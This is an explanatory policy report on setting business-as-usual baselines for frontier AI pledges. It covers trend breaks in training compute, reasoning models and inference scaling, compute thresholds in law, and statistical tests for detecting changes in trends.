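# Trend breaks in frontier AI progress and how to set policy baselines that survive them

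## What a policy baseline is and what a trend break does to it

A policy baseline is the path against which analysts measure a pledge, a rule or the effect of a policy. It is usually business-as-usual (BAU), a projection of what would happen without the new pledge or policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) defines a baseline for its own analysts as "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action". Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising its proposals, a BAU projection has to include what firms, households and public bodies would do as they go on pursuing their aims with the money and rules they already have. For artificial intelligence (AI), BAU therefore includes the chips that companies would buy anyway, the safety work they would do for their own reasons, and the laws already in force.

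Some baselines need no forecast. If a state promises to keep a quantity at its 2025 level, anyone can look up the baseline figure. A business-as-usual (BAU) baseline is harder to establish because it describes a future without the policy, which nobody can observe once the policy is in place.

### What governments use baselines for

One use of a baseline is to estimate what a policy achieves. HM Treasury separates deadweight, the outcomes that would have happened without the intervention, from additionality, the outcomes the intervention produces. The split depends on the business-as-usual path. Overstating the costs and risks of carrying on as before makes government action look too attractive, and understating them makes it look pointless. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, advises agencies that are unsure of the baseline to draw up several and compare each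 policy option with all of them.

Legislators also rely on a baseline, often without naming it, when they write a compute threshold into law. Such a threshold imposes a legal duty on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. How many models the duty covers in a few years depends on how fast training runs grow. Suppose the largest run today uses a fifth of the threshold. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a model reaches the threshold in 12 months; if it doubles each year, that takes about 28 months. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI models, projects how many models will exceed such thresholds up to 2030, with a "conservative" and an "aggressive" scenario on either side of its median. The scenarios differ in the investment behind the largest run, the number of models released each year and how many of those use nearly as much compute as the largest.

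Baselines matter most for judging pledges, especially under pledge-and-review, where each state sets its own pledge and then reports on it. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is the usual model, and several writers want to copy it for AI. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026) argues for a flexible framework of voluntary commitments centred on verification, though it concedes that AI's output is hard to verify. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) proposes a more detailed framework, with separate layers for separate domains, phased implementation and technical help for developing countries. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* is more critical of the precedent, which took 21 years of climate conferences to reach and whose core terms on cutting emissions are not binding. A venue for such talks now exists.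 According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, all 193 UN member states met at a forum on AI governance for the first time in Geneva in July 2026, and they will meet again in New York in May 2027.

When states write their own pledges, compliance proves little, because states readily comply with agreements that require only small departures from what they would have done anyway. To find out whether a pledge requires a state to change its behavior, a reviewer has to compare it with the business-as-usual (BAU) path, which the same state often drew.

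### What drives AI progress, and what "frontier" means

A BAU path for AI rests on assumptions about the inputs to progress. The easiest input to measure is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, because developers run more chips in parallel, train for longer and buy better chips. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

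Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model. A developer can often get better answers by letting the model compute for longer on each question, so inference adds capability as well as running costs. Inference compute also grows at its own rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

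Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that by 2019, matching the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet took 44 times less compute than it had originally, which means that efficiency had doubled every 16 months. The last input is data, meaning text, images and, increasingly, the simulated environments in which models practise.

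The growth rates of these inputs multiply. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that training compute grows four to five times a year and algorithmic efficiency about three times, for a combined 12 to 15 times. It calls the product an "effective capability gain", which is generous, since both factors are inputs and nobody has shown that capability rises in step with them. Still, the calculation shows the risk of watching only one input. If training compute slowed to doubling each year while efficiency kept tripling, the combined growth would be six times a year, but an analyst whose baseline tracked only training compute would see growth of two times and miss the efficiency gains. Analysts watch compute anyway, because data and algorithmic ideas are much harder to count.

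"Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 used the word for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The set changes quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. By 17 November Epoch AI had already tested GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its *Our latest work*. For statistical work, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* uses a more precise definition, under which a frontier model is one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute on the day of its release. Between 2010 and May 2024 training compute grew 5.3-fold a year among these models and 4.1-fold a year among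 notable models of all sizes, so the trend depends on the definition.

### How a break defeats an extrapolation

Extrapolation means extending a past trend forward on the assumption that it continues. A trend break is a lasting change in the slope or level of a series, whereas a single model well above the trend line may be noise. Training compute has had both kinds of break. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months; from 2010 it doubled about every six. An analyst who missed this change in slope would have been further off each year. Then in late 2015, starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, large companies began to train models on 10 to 100 times more compute than their contemporaries. An analyst who missed this one-off jump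 but had the growth rate right would have stayed wrong by roughly the same factor.

The main input to AI progress can also change. The series an analyst tracks may then stay on trend while its relationship to capability changes. This happened with reasoning models, which developers train to work through long intermediate steps before answering and which get part of their performance from inference compute.

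An invented example shows how a change of slope affects a pledge. An index of AI capability stands at 100 and has risen 10 points a year. A state extrapolates that trend to set a business-as-usual baseline of 130 after three years. It pledges to keep the index's growth over that period a quarter below the baseline's 30 points, so the index must end at or below 122.5.

| What happens | Index after three years | Result against the pledge of 122.5 | Real cut in growth |
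|---|---|---|---|
| Trend stays at 10; the state cuts growth by a quarter | 122.5 | Kept exactly | 25% |
| Trend becomes 20; the state cuts growth by a quarter | 145 | Missed by 22.5 points | 25% |
| Trend becomes 6; the state does nothing | 118 | Kept with 4.5 points to spare | 0% |

In the middle row, the state did everything it promised. The index would have reached 160 without its effort, but growth is still 50% above the baseline, so reviewers record a failure. In the bottom row, the entire apparent 40% cut is deadweight, meaning it would have happened without the state's effort, but the state gets credit for it.

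The general rule is short. Let *e* be the real cut in growth, *a* the apparent cut against the baseline, and *r* the true BAU growth divided by the growth assumed in the baseline. Then

1 − *a* = (1 − *e*) × *r*.

With *r* = 2 and a real cut of 0.25, the right-hand side is 1.5, which is the 50% excess. With *r* = 0.6 and no effort, it is 0.6, which is the 40% cut. A state that pledges a 25% cut meets its pledge with no effort whenever *r* is 0.75 or less, and a state that makes exactly that cut fails whenever *r* exceeds 1. If the trend doubled, the state would have to cut growth by 62.5% from the new trend to keep its pledge. The rule also gives states a reason to overstate the past trend. If a state's analysts put it at 12 instead of 10, 25% less is 9, and the pledge requires a real cut of only 10%.

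A jump causes a different problem. Suppose a foreign invention adds 15 points to the index in the first year, on top of the old growth of 10 a year, which then continues. A state that cuts that growth by a quarter ends at 137.5 and misses its target by 15 points, even though it grew by 7.5 points in each of the following two years, as promised. It will pass reviews of yearly growth in those two years but permanently fail reviews of the level.

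The invented numbers are fairly close to real ones. Epoch AI estimates that the top ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

One trend break can also follow another. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argues that policymakers are tempted into complacency during a plateau while cheaper computing power, energy supply and talent continue to accumulate, so that progress afterward can be explosive. In the example, an analyst who redraws the baseline during a lull writes down 6 just before the trend becomes 20. Leicht concludes that governments should rely less on predictions and focus on their capacity to monitor the field. He is right about the capacity, but a pledge worded as a cut from BAU still needs a projection,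 and good monitoring is useful for showing early that the projection is wrong.

### The 2018 estimate of compute growth

An older case shows the same thing with real figures. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the computation used to train well-known AI systems since 2012. It added up the operations in a model's design, or multiplied the number of chips by the training time and an assumed rate of use, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three. The fitted trend doubled every 3.4 months, roughly tenfold a year, from AlexNet to the 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI cautioned that cost would eventually limit the trend and that past trends could not show how long it would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that growth would stop in the short term. Two months later, Carey (2018), writing for the forecasting group AI Impacts, warned that experiments would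 soon become unaffordable at that rate.

The 2018 trend line failed almost immediately. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to a count by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues report. At the 2018 pace, compute would have doubled nine times in the 31 months between the two systems, growing more than 500-fold, so the extrapolation overshot by a factor of about 370. A government that had pledged in 2018 to keep compute growth a quarter below the line would have met its pledge without taking any action.

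| Estimate | Models and period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale systems, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release, from 2018 to May 2024 | 5.8 months (from growth of 4.2 times a year) |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months |

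A refit of nearly the same years with about twice as many systems gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Sevilla and colleagues think the problem was that OpenAI fitted one line to both ordinary models and a few very expensive ones from large companies, which arrived late in the period and made the line steeper. They offer this explanation tentatively. They chose the expensive group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards, and they acknowledge that its slower growth may be noise.

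Epoch AI later tripled the number of compute estimates and found strong evidence that growth at the frontier had slowed, probably around 2018, though the break could have come anytime between late 2016 and summer 2019. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as untypical, and including both lowers the estimate of growth after the break from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

Extrapolation did better from the next starting point, GPT-3. Epoch AI later checked what an analyst could have projected in 2020 from the 3×10²³ FLOP used to train it. Growth of four times a year gives 1×10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, against an estimated 2×10²⁵. An analyst with only the data from before GPT-3 would have had to choose between 3.2 times a year, the rate for all notable models, and 6.9 times, the rate for frontier models. Those rates put GPT-4 between about 0.8×10²⁵ and 7×10²⁵ FLOP,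 a nearly ninefold range that includes the estimate.

### The order of the decisions

Anyone setting or judging a baseline for frontier AI does best to take the decisions in order. The analyst first picks what to measure, a choice that reasoning models have made harder, and tests whether the trend in that measure has really changed. Next, the analyst considers three disturbances that cannot be predicted from a fitted line: a sudden gain in efficiency, such as the one the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed in 2025; export controls that change how many chips a country can buy; and AI systems that speed up AI research, leaving no steady "normal" pace to project. The analyst then chooses which period of past data to estimate the trend from and states a range around the result. Finally, the analyst decides whether the baseline stays fixed for the whole pledge period or moves by an agreed rule,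 a question climate negotiators have faced for years, and writes down in advance which events will trigger a revision.

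## Choosing what to measure after the shift to reasoning models

Until 2024, analysts who needed one quantity to project for frontier AI usually picked training compute. Outsiders can estimate it, because a large training run takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It was also a fair guide to how good a model would be, because researchers had found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction errors fall at a steady rate as developers add compute and data. Caputo (2025) observes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major rule on frontier AI, in force or in draft, relied on this link between compute and capability.

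Reasoning models loosened that link, although the training compute of the largest models kept growing at about its old rate.

### How developers train and run a reasoning model

Developers first pre-train a language model by feeding it trillions of tokens, which are short pieces of words, and adjusting it until it predicts the next token well. They then refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

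A reasoning model has an extra stage of post-training with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good results instead of providing examples to copy. Developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises with known answers or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its intermediate steps, and the training software makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. After many repetitions, the model produces long chains of steps in which it breaks problems into parts, tries another method when one fails, and corrects its own mistakes.

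The finished model generates its answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the network for each token, so a chain of 30,000 tokens takes about 30 times as much compute as one of 1,000. The extra passes help because each pass does a fixed amount of computing, however hard the question is, and later passes can build on intermediate results the model has written down. Users can also run a model many times on one question and keep the best answer. Toby Ord writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that the extra compute helps most where a solution is easy to verify and where the task would take a person a long time.

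Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, also gives a rough formula for the compute that a model uses over its lifetime:

C ≈ N×D + P + d×N×I.

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), D the number of tokens in the training data, P the compute for post-training, d the number of questions users ask and I the number of tokens per answer. For a model of GPT-4's class, he takes N as 10¹², D as 10¹³ and I as 10³. With these values, answering questions uses more compute than pre-training did after D/I, or 10 billion, questions. If answers become 100 times longer, this happens after 100 million questions. An analyst who tracks training compute counts N×D and perhaps P, but misses the compute used to answer questions, which reasoning models increase.

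### What the extra compute bought

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and published two graphs of the model family's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition exam. The score rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, and from about 33% to about 66% with 100 times as much RL training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds the same gain from inference for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of the exam and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The pattern is common, but some models level off below 80% on some benchmarks.

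Most of the early gain from reasoning models came from longer answers. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares a base model with a reasoning model of the same generation. On hard mathematics problems, RL training added 6 percentage points at a fixed answer length, and answers up to 30 times as long added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. The developer pays for the training once, but running costs up to 30 times as high recur with every question.

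OpenAI's o3 scored 76% to 88% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 25% to 32% for o1, according to a chart in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the first version of Ord's governance paper. For these scores, o3 used up to 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

RL training also grew quickly, from a very low base. Ord estimates that o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1, and that GPT-5 probably had ten times as much as o3. At each step the newer model needed about a third as many tokens to match its predecessor's score. By July 2025 xAI was using about as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as on pre-training. The table extends Ord's rough figures by one more tenfold step, with pre-training held at 1.

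| Stage | RL compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| o3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| Ten times more RL | 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| Ten times more again | 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Ord estimates that a millionfold increase in RL compute gives about the same gain as a hundredfold increase in pre-training, so each tenfold step in the table is equivalent to about 2.15 times as much pre-training. An analyst tracking training compute would have recorded 9% growth between o1 and o3 and missed most of the gain. From Grok 4 onwards, the same analyst would record 5.5-fold growth for a gain of the same size, so the series would first understate progress and then overstate it.

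These rates are shaky. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objects that he reads slopes off a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers. Better algorithms can also increase the gains from RL. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer method improved scores more than twice as fast as an older one. Epoch AI's own estimate for the early period is far higher than Ord's. It puts tripling post-training compute as at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, whereas Ord's rates make it only as useful as multiplying pre-training compute by about 1.4. Part of the difference may come from whether the gain includes the effect of longer answers. Neither estimate gives analysts a fixed rate for converting training compute into capability, which they would need to project capability from training compute.

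According to Epoch AI, every model that set a record on the ECI between June 2025 and June 2026 was a reasoning model. The record rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Ord's argument about where the compute goes

Ord's governance paper starts from the claim that scaling up pre-training no longer improves models as much as it used to. Developers reported modest gains from models much larger than GPT-4, possibly because good training text is running short. If growth in compute now goes into inference, he argues, the consequences depend on whether developers use it to answer users after deployment or during training. In the second case, they run a model at great length in the laboratory and train a new model on the results.

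If pre-trained models stay near GPT-5's level while the compute per answer rises 100-fold, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of a new model, so its effect on the economy in the first weeks would be smaller. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, which would give governments time to study them. Stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) would be less attractive, because the thief would still have to pay for the compute behind each answer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be somewhat less useful and less dangerous for the same reason. Developers can also spread inference over many sites, while pre-training works best in one very large data centre, so governments that monitor the largest data centres would see less AI activity.

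Compute thresholds are affected most in this case. Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷. The Forethought version gives a rule of thumb that adds 0.7 to the orders of magnitude of pre-training for each extra order of magnitude of inference, so the example comes to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The evidence he cites is consistent with values from 0.5 to 1, which would make the model equivalent to one trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Across that range, a model trained with far less compute than the European threshold performs like one above it.

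Developers can also use inference during training. The simplest use is to make good synthetic data. A reasoning model writes many proofs or programs, software checks them, and the developer trains the next model on the best ones. This could restart the scaling of pre-training. In a more ambitious version, the developer gives a model a lot of inference compute so that it performs above its normal level, trains a new model to match that performance without the extra compute, and repeats the process with the new model.

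Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself while searching through thousands of possible continuations, then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 40 days its estimated rating was 5,185, against the low 3,000s for the best human players. With the search switched off, it played at 3,055, about the level of a professional. It is uncertain whether the method would work for language models, and Ord lists several ways it could stall. If it did work, a company's internal models would improve quickly without outsiders seeing it.

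| | Inference at deployment | Inference during training |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Matter somewhat less, because each user pays for the long answers | Matter as much as before, because the gain ends up in the weights |
| Data centres | Developers can use many smaller sites | Large sites stay important if synthetic data revives pre-training |
| Compute thresholds | Miss capability added after training | Count the compute, though outsiders may not see the model for a long time |

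Ord makes the claims in the left-hand column and the threshold entry on the right. The other two entries on the right follow from the mechanism he describes. He notes that the EU AI Act requires oversight only once a company places a model on the European market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may also cover models a company never releases.

### What Ord changed between February and October 2025

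The October version, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published, keeps the structure and most of the examples but makes weaker claims. In February, Ord wrote that scaling inference at deployment would "derail" governance through training compute thresholds; in October, he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" measures that rely on them. The heading "Breaking the strategy" became "Complicate the strategy". Ord now says inference scaling reduces the value of securing weights and the importance of open-weight models only "somewhat", because someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs a few very good answers and can afford to pay for long ones. Inference scaling therefore raises the number of models that are dangerous in that person's hands.

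He also added a defence of thresholds that the February text lacked, arguing that models with a lot of training compute gain from inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold. He dropped the 0.7 rule of thumb and softened "explosive growth" from repeated distillation to "more rapid growth", noting that nobody had yet been seen to make the method work for language models. He went further than before on one point, and now expects chip export controls and customer checks by cloud companies to work less well, because many more firms can supply inference than can supply a giant training run.

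The October position is sounder for setting a baseline because ranking models by training compute is still informative, while the February text could lead an analyst to drop compute altogether. However, a given level of compute no longer corresponds to the same level of capability for long enough to support a projection over several years.

### Did training compute stop tracking capability?

GPT-5 is the best-known case. OpenAI had multiplied training compute by about 100 with each full generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone to stay on that trend. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but it beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. If a government had pledged to limit OpenAI's next flagship to half the training compute that the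 trend predicted, it would have met the pledge without effort, and the model would still have improved.

Epoch AI's explanation is mainly about cost and time. In its illustrative figures, $2 million of post-training with the new techniques could replace about nine-tenths of a $200 million pre-training run. Applying the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had time for, because competitors were ahead of it in coding. The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

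The opposite case is that pre-training still works and developers temporarily found a cheaper way to improve models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimates the relationship between pre-training compute and benchmark scores from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, too short a time for efficiency to change much. GPT-4.5 falls on or above the resulting line. Epoch AI also expects growth in training compute to resume. By one estimate, post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon match pre-training compute, and any further growth would then show up in the total. Training compute at the frontier never flattened, and in November 2026 Epoch AI still found it growing at the old rate, which comes to about 10,000-fold since 2020 among the five largest models.

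When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Using those estimates to test whether compute tracks capability is partly circular, because they were derived from benchmark scores in the first place. Estimates can also differ widely. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4, while tmychow believes it used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. Epoch AI does not estimate training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, because their scores also depend on inference.

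### The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model by decision. According to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a model starts to count as general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP. Caputo expects the 10²⁵ threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office has scarce resources and needs a clear cutoff to decide which models to examine.

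In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a trigger at 10²⁶ FLOP for models and another at 10²⁰ FLOP per second for data centres. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ figure, along with a company revenue threshold.

Reasoning models can be highly capable while staying below both compute thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. In April 2025, o4-mini still solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by writing some 43 million tokens. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the same score on its low setting. Ord suspects that deep research, an OpenAI tool built on o3, outperforms a system pre-trained on 10²⁶ FLOP while using less compute than that.

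How much of a reasoning model's compute counts is also debatable. The Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training. Ord includes inference during training, so Grok 4's RL would count in full. Caputo thinks the phrase must be read quite broadly to cover the sources of reasoning models' capability. Compute used to answer customers doesn't count under either reading, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to take it into account when they assess risks. Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models with post-training for long reasoning, but admits that this would make the threshold less clear, when clarity is its main merit.

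### Forecasts of how many models would cross

Two forecasts published in spring 2025 estimated how many AI models would exceed compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gave a median of 7 models above 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, 24 for 2026 and 81 for 2028. It also forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its 2030 forecast was 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

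The counts so far are lower than the forecasts but do not refute them. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and 22 more that it cannot rule out, so the true number at that date was between 33 and 55. Developers released about 15 a year between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and mid-2025. Reaching even 103 by the end of 2028 would take 20 a year, which is plausible if investment keeps growing. The list has estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4 brought the total to three in July 2025, compared with forecasts of seven to ten by the end of the year.

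Epoch AI's forecast assumes that past trends will continue and leaves open how inference scaling would affect training runs. If other developers follow GPT-5 and put their effort into smaller models, fewer models will cross the compute threshold than projected, and a regulator who takes the shortfall as a sign of slower progress will be wrong. Eight of the 33 listed models, including o1 and o3, have no compute figure, so an auditor could not settle the question from public information. Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold defined relative to the largest training run, which captures a steady 14 to 16 models a year and makes the regulator's workload much easier to project.

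### Five candidate quantities

| Quantity | What it misses | How a company or state can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Inference, experiments, gains in efficiency | Train a small model on a larger model's output and report only the small run; stop just below a threshold |
| Total compute | Efficiency, and whether chips do research or serve customers | Rent chips abroad or through another firm |
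| Capability score | Unreleased models and skills outside the benchmarks | Test with a small inference budget to look slow, or a large one to look fast |
| Cost of a fixed capability | New capabilities at the frontier | Sell below cost; tune a small model to the chosen benchmark |
| Gap to the leader | Progress that leader and follower make together | The leader withholds its best model; the follower copies its outputs |

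Developers know a model's training compute before the run begins, unlike its test scores, so a law can require notice of a model that does not exist yet. But training compute alone is a poor baseline for a period of several years, because the rate at which it translates into capability is unstable. It also has no agreed definition. Epoch AI asks whether a small model trained on a larger model's output should count the larger model's compute as its own, and the answer could change the figure many times over.

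Total compute includes what a company uses for experiments, training and answering customers. It would have captured growth that training compute missed. OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship's final training run probably shrank. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Since September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has provided outside estimates of total compute for five leading developers. A national total is a weaker guide to the frontier because much of the world's AI compute is used by others. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Total compute also has trend breaks. Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips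 fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024.

A capability score comes closest to what most pledges are about, but it depends on how much inference compute the tester uses. On the o1 graph, each tenfold increase in inference compute added about 30 percentage points. A state trying to appear on target could test with a tenth of the usual compute and report a score about 30 points lower. Pledges based on scores therefore have to specify the amount of compute or require results at several amounts. Scores also have measurement error. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI is about 6 points wide, equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Testing one model is not enough to judge a pledge that depends on a smaller difference.

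Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability has fallen very roughly five- to tenfold a year. This cost shows how fast a capability spreads to people with less money, so it suits a pledge about misuse better than one about the frontier. Benchmarks may overstate how much the cost has fallen, because small models trained on a larger model's answers do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle in use.

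Unlike the other quantities, the gap to the leader cancels out a trend break that affects everybody. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, trailed the closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. An analyst has to choose the unit carefully. Suppose a follower is 5 points behind a leader and both gain 10 points a year, so the gap is six months. If both speed up to 20 points a year, a follower that stays 5 points behind is now only three months behind, while one that stays six months behind is now 10 points behind. Whether a pledge to keep the gap constant had been met would therefore depend on the unit it specified.

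## Testing whether a trend has really changed

After choosing a quantity, the analyst has to decide whether its past values follow one trend or two. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the ECI rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. Over three years, the first rate adds about 25 points and the second about 46.

A chart alone cannot show whether a trend has really changed. One straight line fitted to four years of record scores explains about 94% of their variation, and two lines explain 96.5%. The analyst needs a rule for deciding when such a small improvement is evidence of a change, and then has to check whether the change is in AI progress or in how people measure it.

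### How the ECI and the time horizon work

Models outgrow most benchmarks within one to three years, so no single test covers the whole period. Epoch AI therefore joins dozens of benchmarks with a formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise once capability passes that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a harder set of competition problems. GPT-5 got 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on the main part of FrontierMath. Because the two models' tests overlap, Epoch AI can place both on one scale. GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale, which is set by convention so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

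The other main series comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, based on more than a hundred software tasks that human experts have also timed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the calculation. For each model, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

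p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. Because horizons grow by multiplication, analysts usually fit trends to their logarithm, where each doubling is an equal step.

### Fitting two lines instead of one

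Segmented regression fits two straight lines that meet at a date estimated from the data:

y = a + b×t + c×max(0, t − τ).

To estimate when a trend changed, a computer tries many possible dates. For each one, it fits a line whose slope can change at that date, minimising the sum of squared gaps between the line and the data. It keeps the date with the smallest sum. Epoch AI started with 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It tried 5,000 dates, and the best fit was a change on 8 April 2024, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

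Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because the extra slope can be zero. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = n × ln(S/n) + k × ln(n).

Here n is the number of data points, S is the sum of squared gaps and k is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. With 17 points, each parameter adds 2.8 to the BIC. The two-line model has two more parameters than the single line, the second slope and the break date, which together add 5.7. Its better fit lowers the first term by about 9, so its BIC is lower, at 47.0 against 50.4.

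Epoch AI converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence for a break. The data are 5.7 times as likely if there are two trends as if there is one. An analyst who began with odds of four to one against a break would end up thinking a break slightly more likely than not.

Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from its data, and two lines had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. The size and date of the speed-up are less certain than the speed-up itself. The 90% range for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the range for the date of the break is March 2023 to August 2024.

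Economists have more formal tests. In the Chow test, from 1960, the analyst picks a date in advance, fits separate lines before and after it, and uses an F-statistic to check whether they reduce the squared error of a single line by more than chance would. The F-statistic compares the reduction in error per added parameter with the error that remains. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for finding several breaks at unknown dates.

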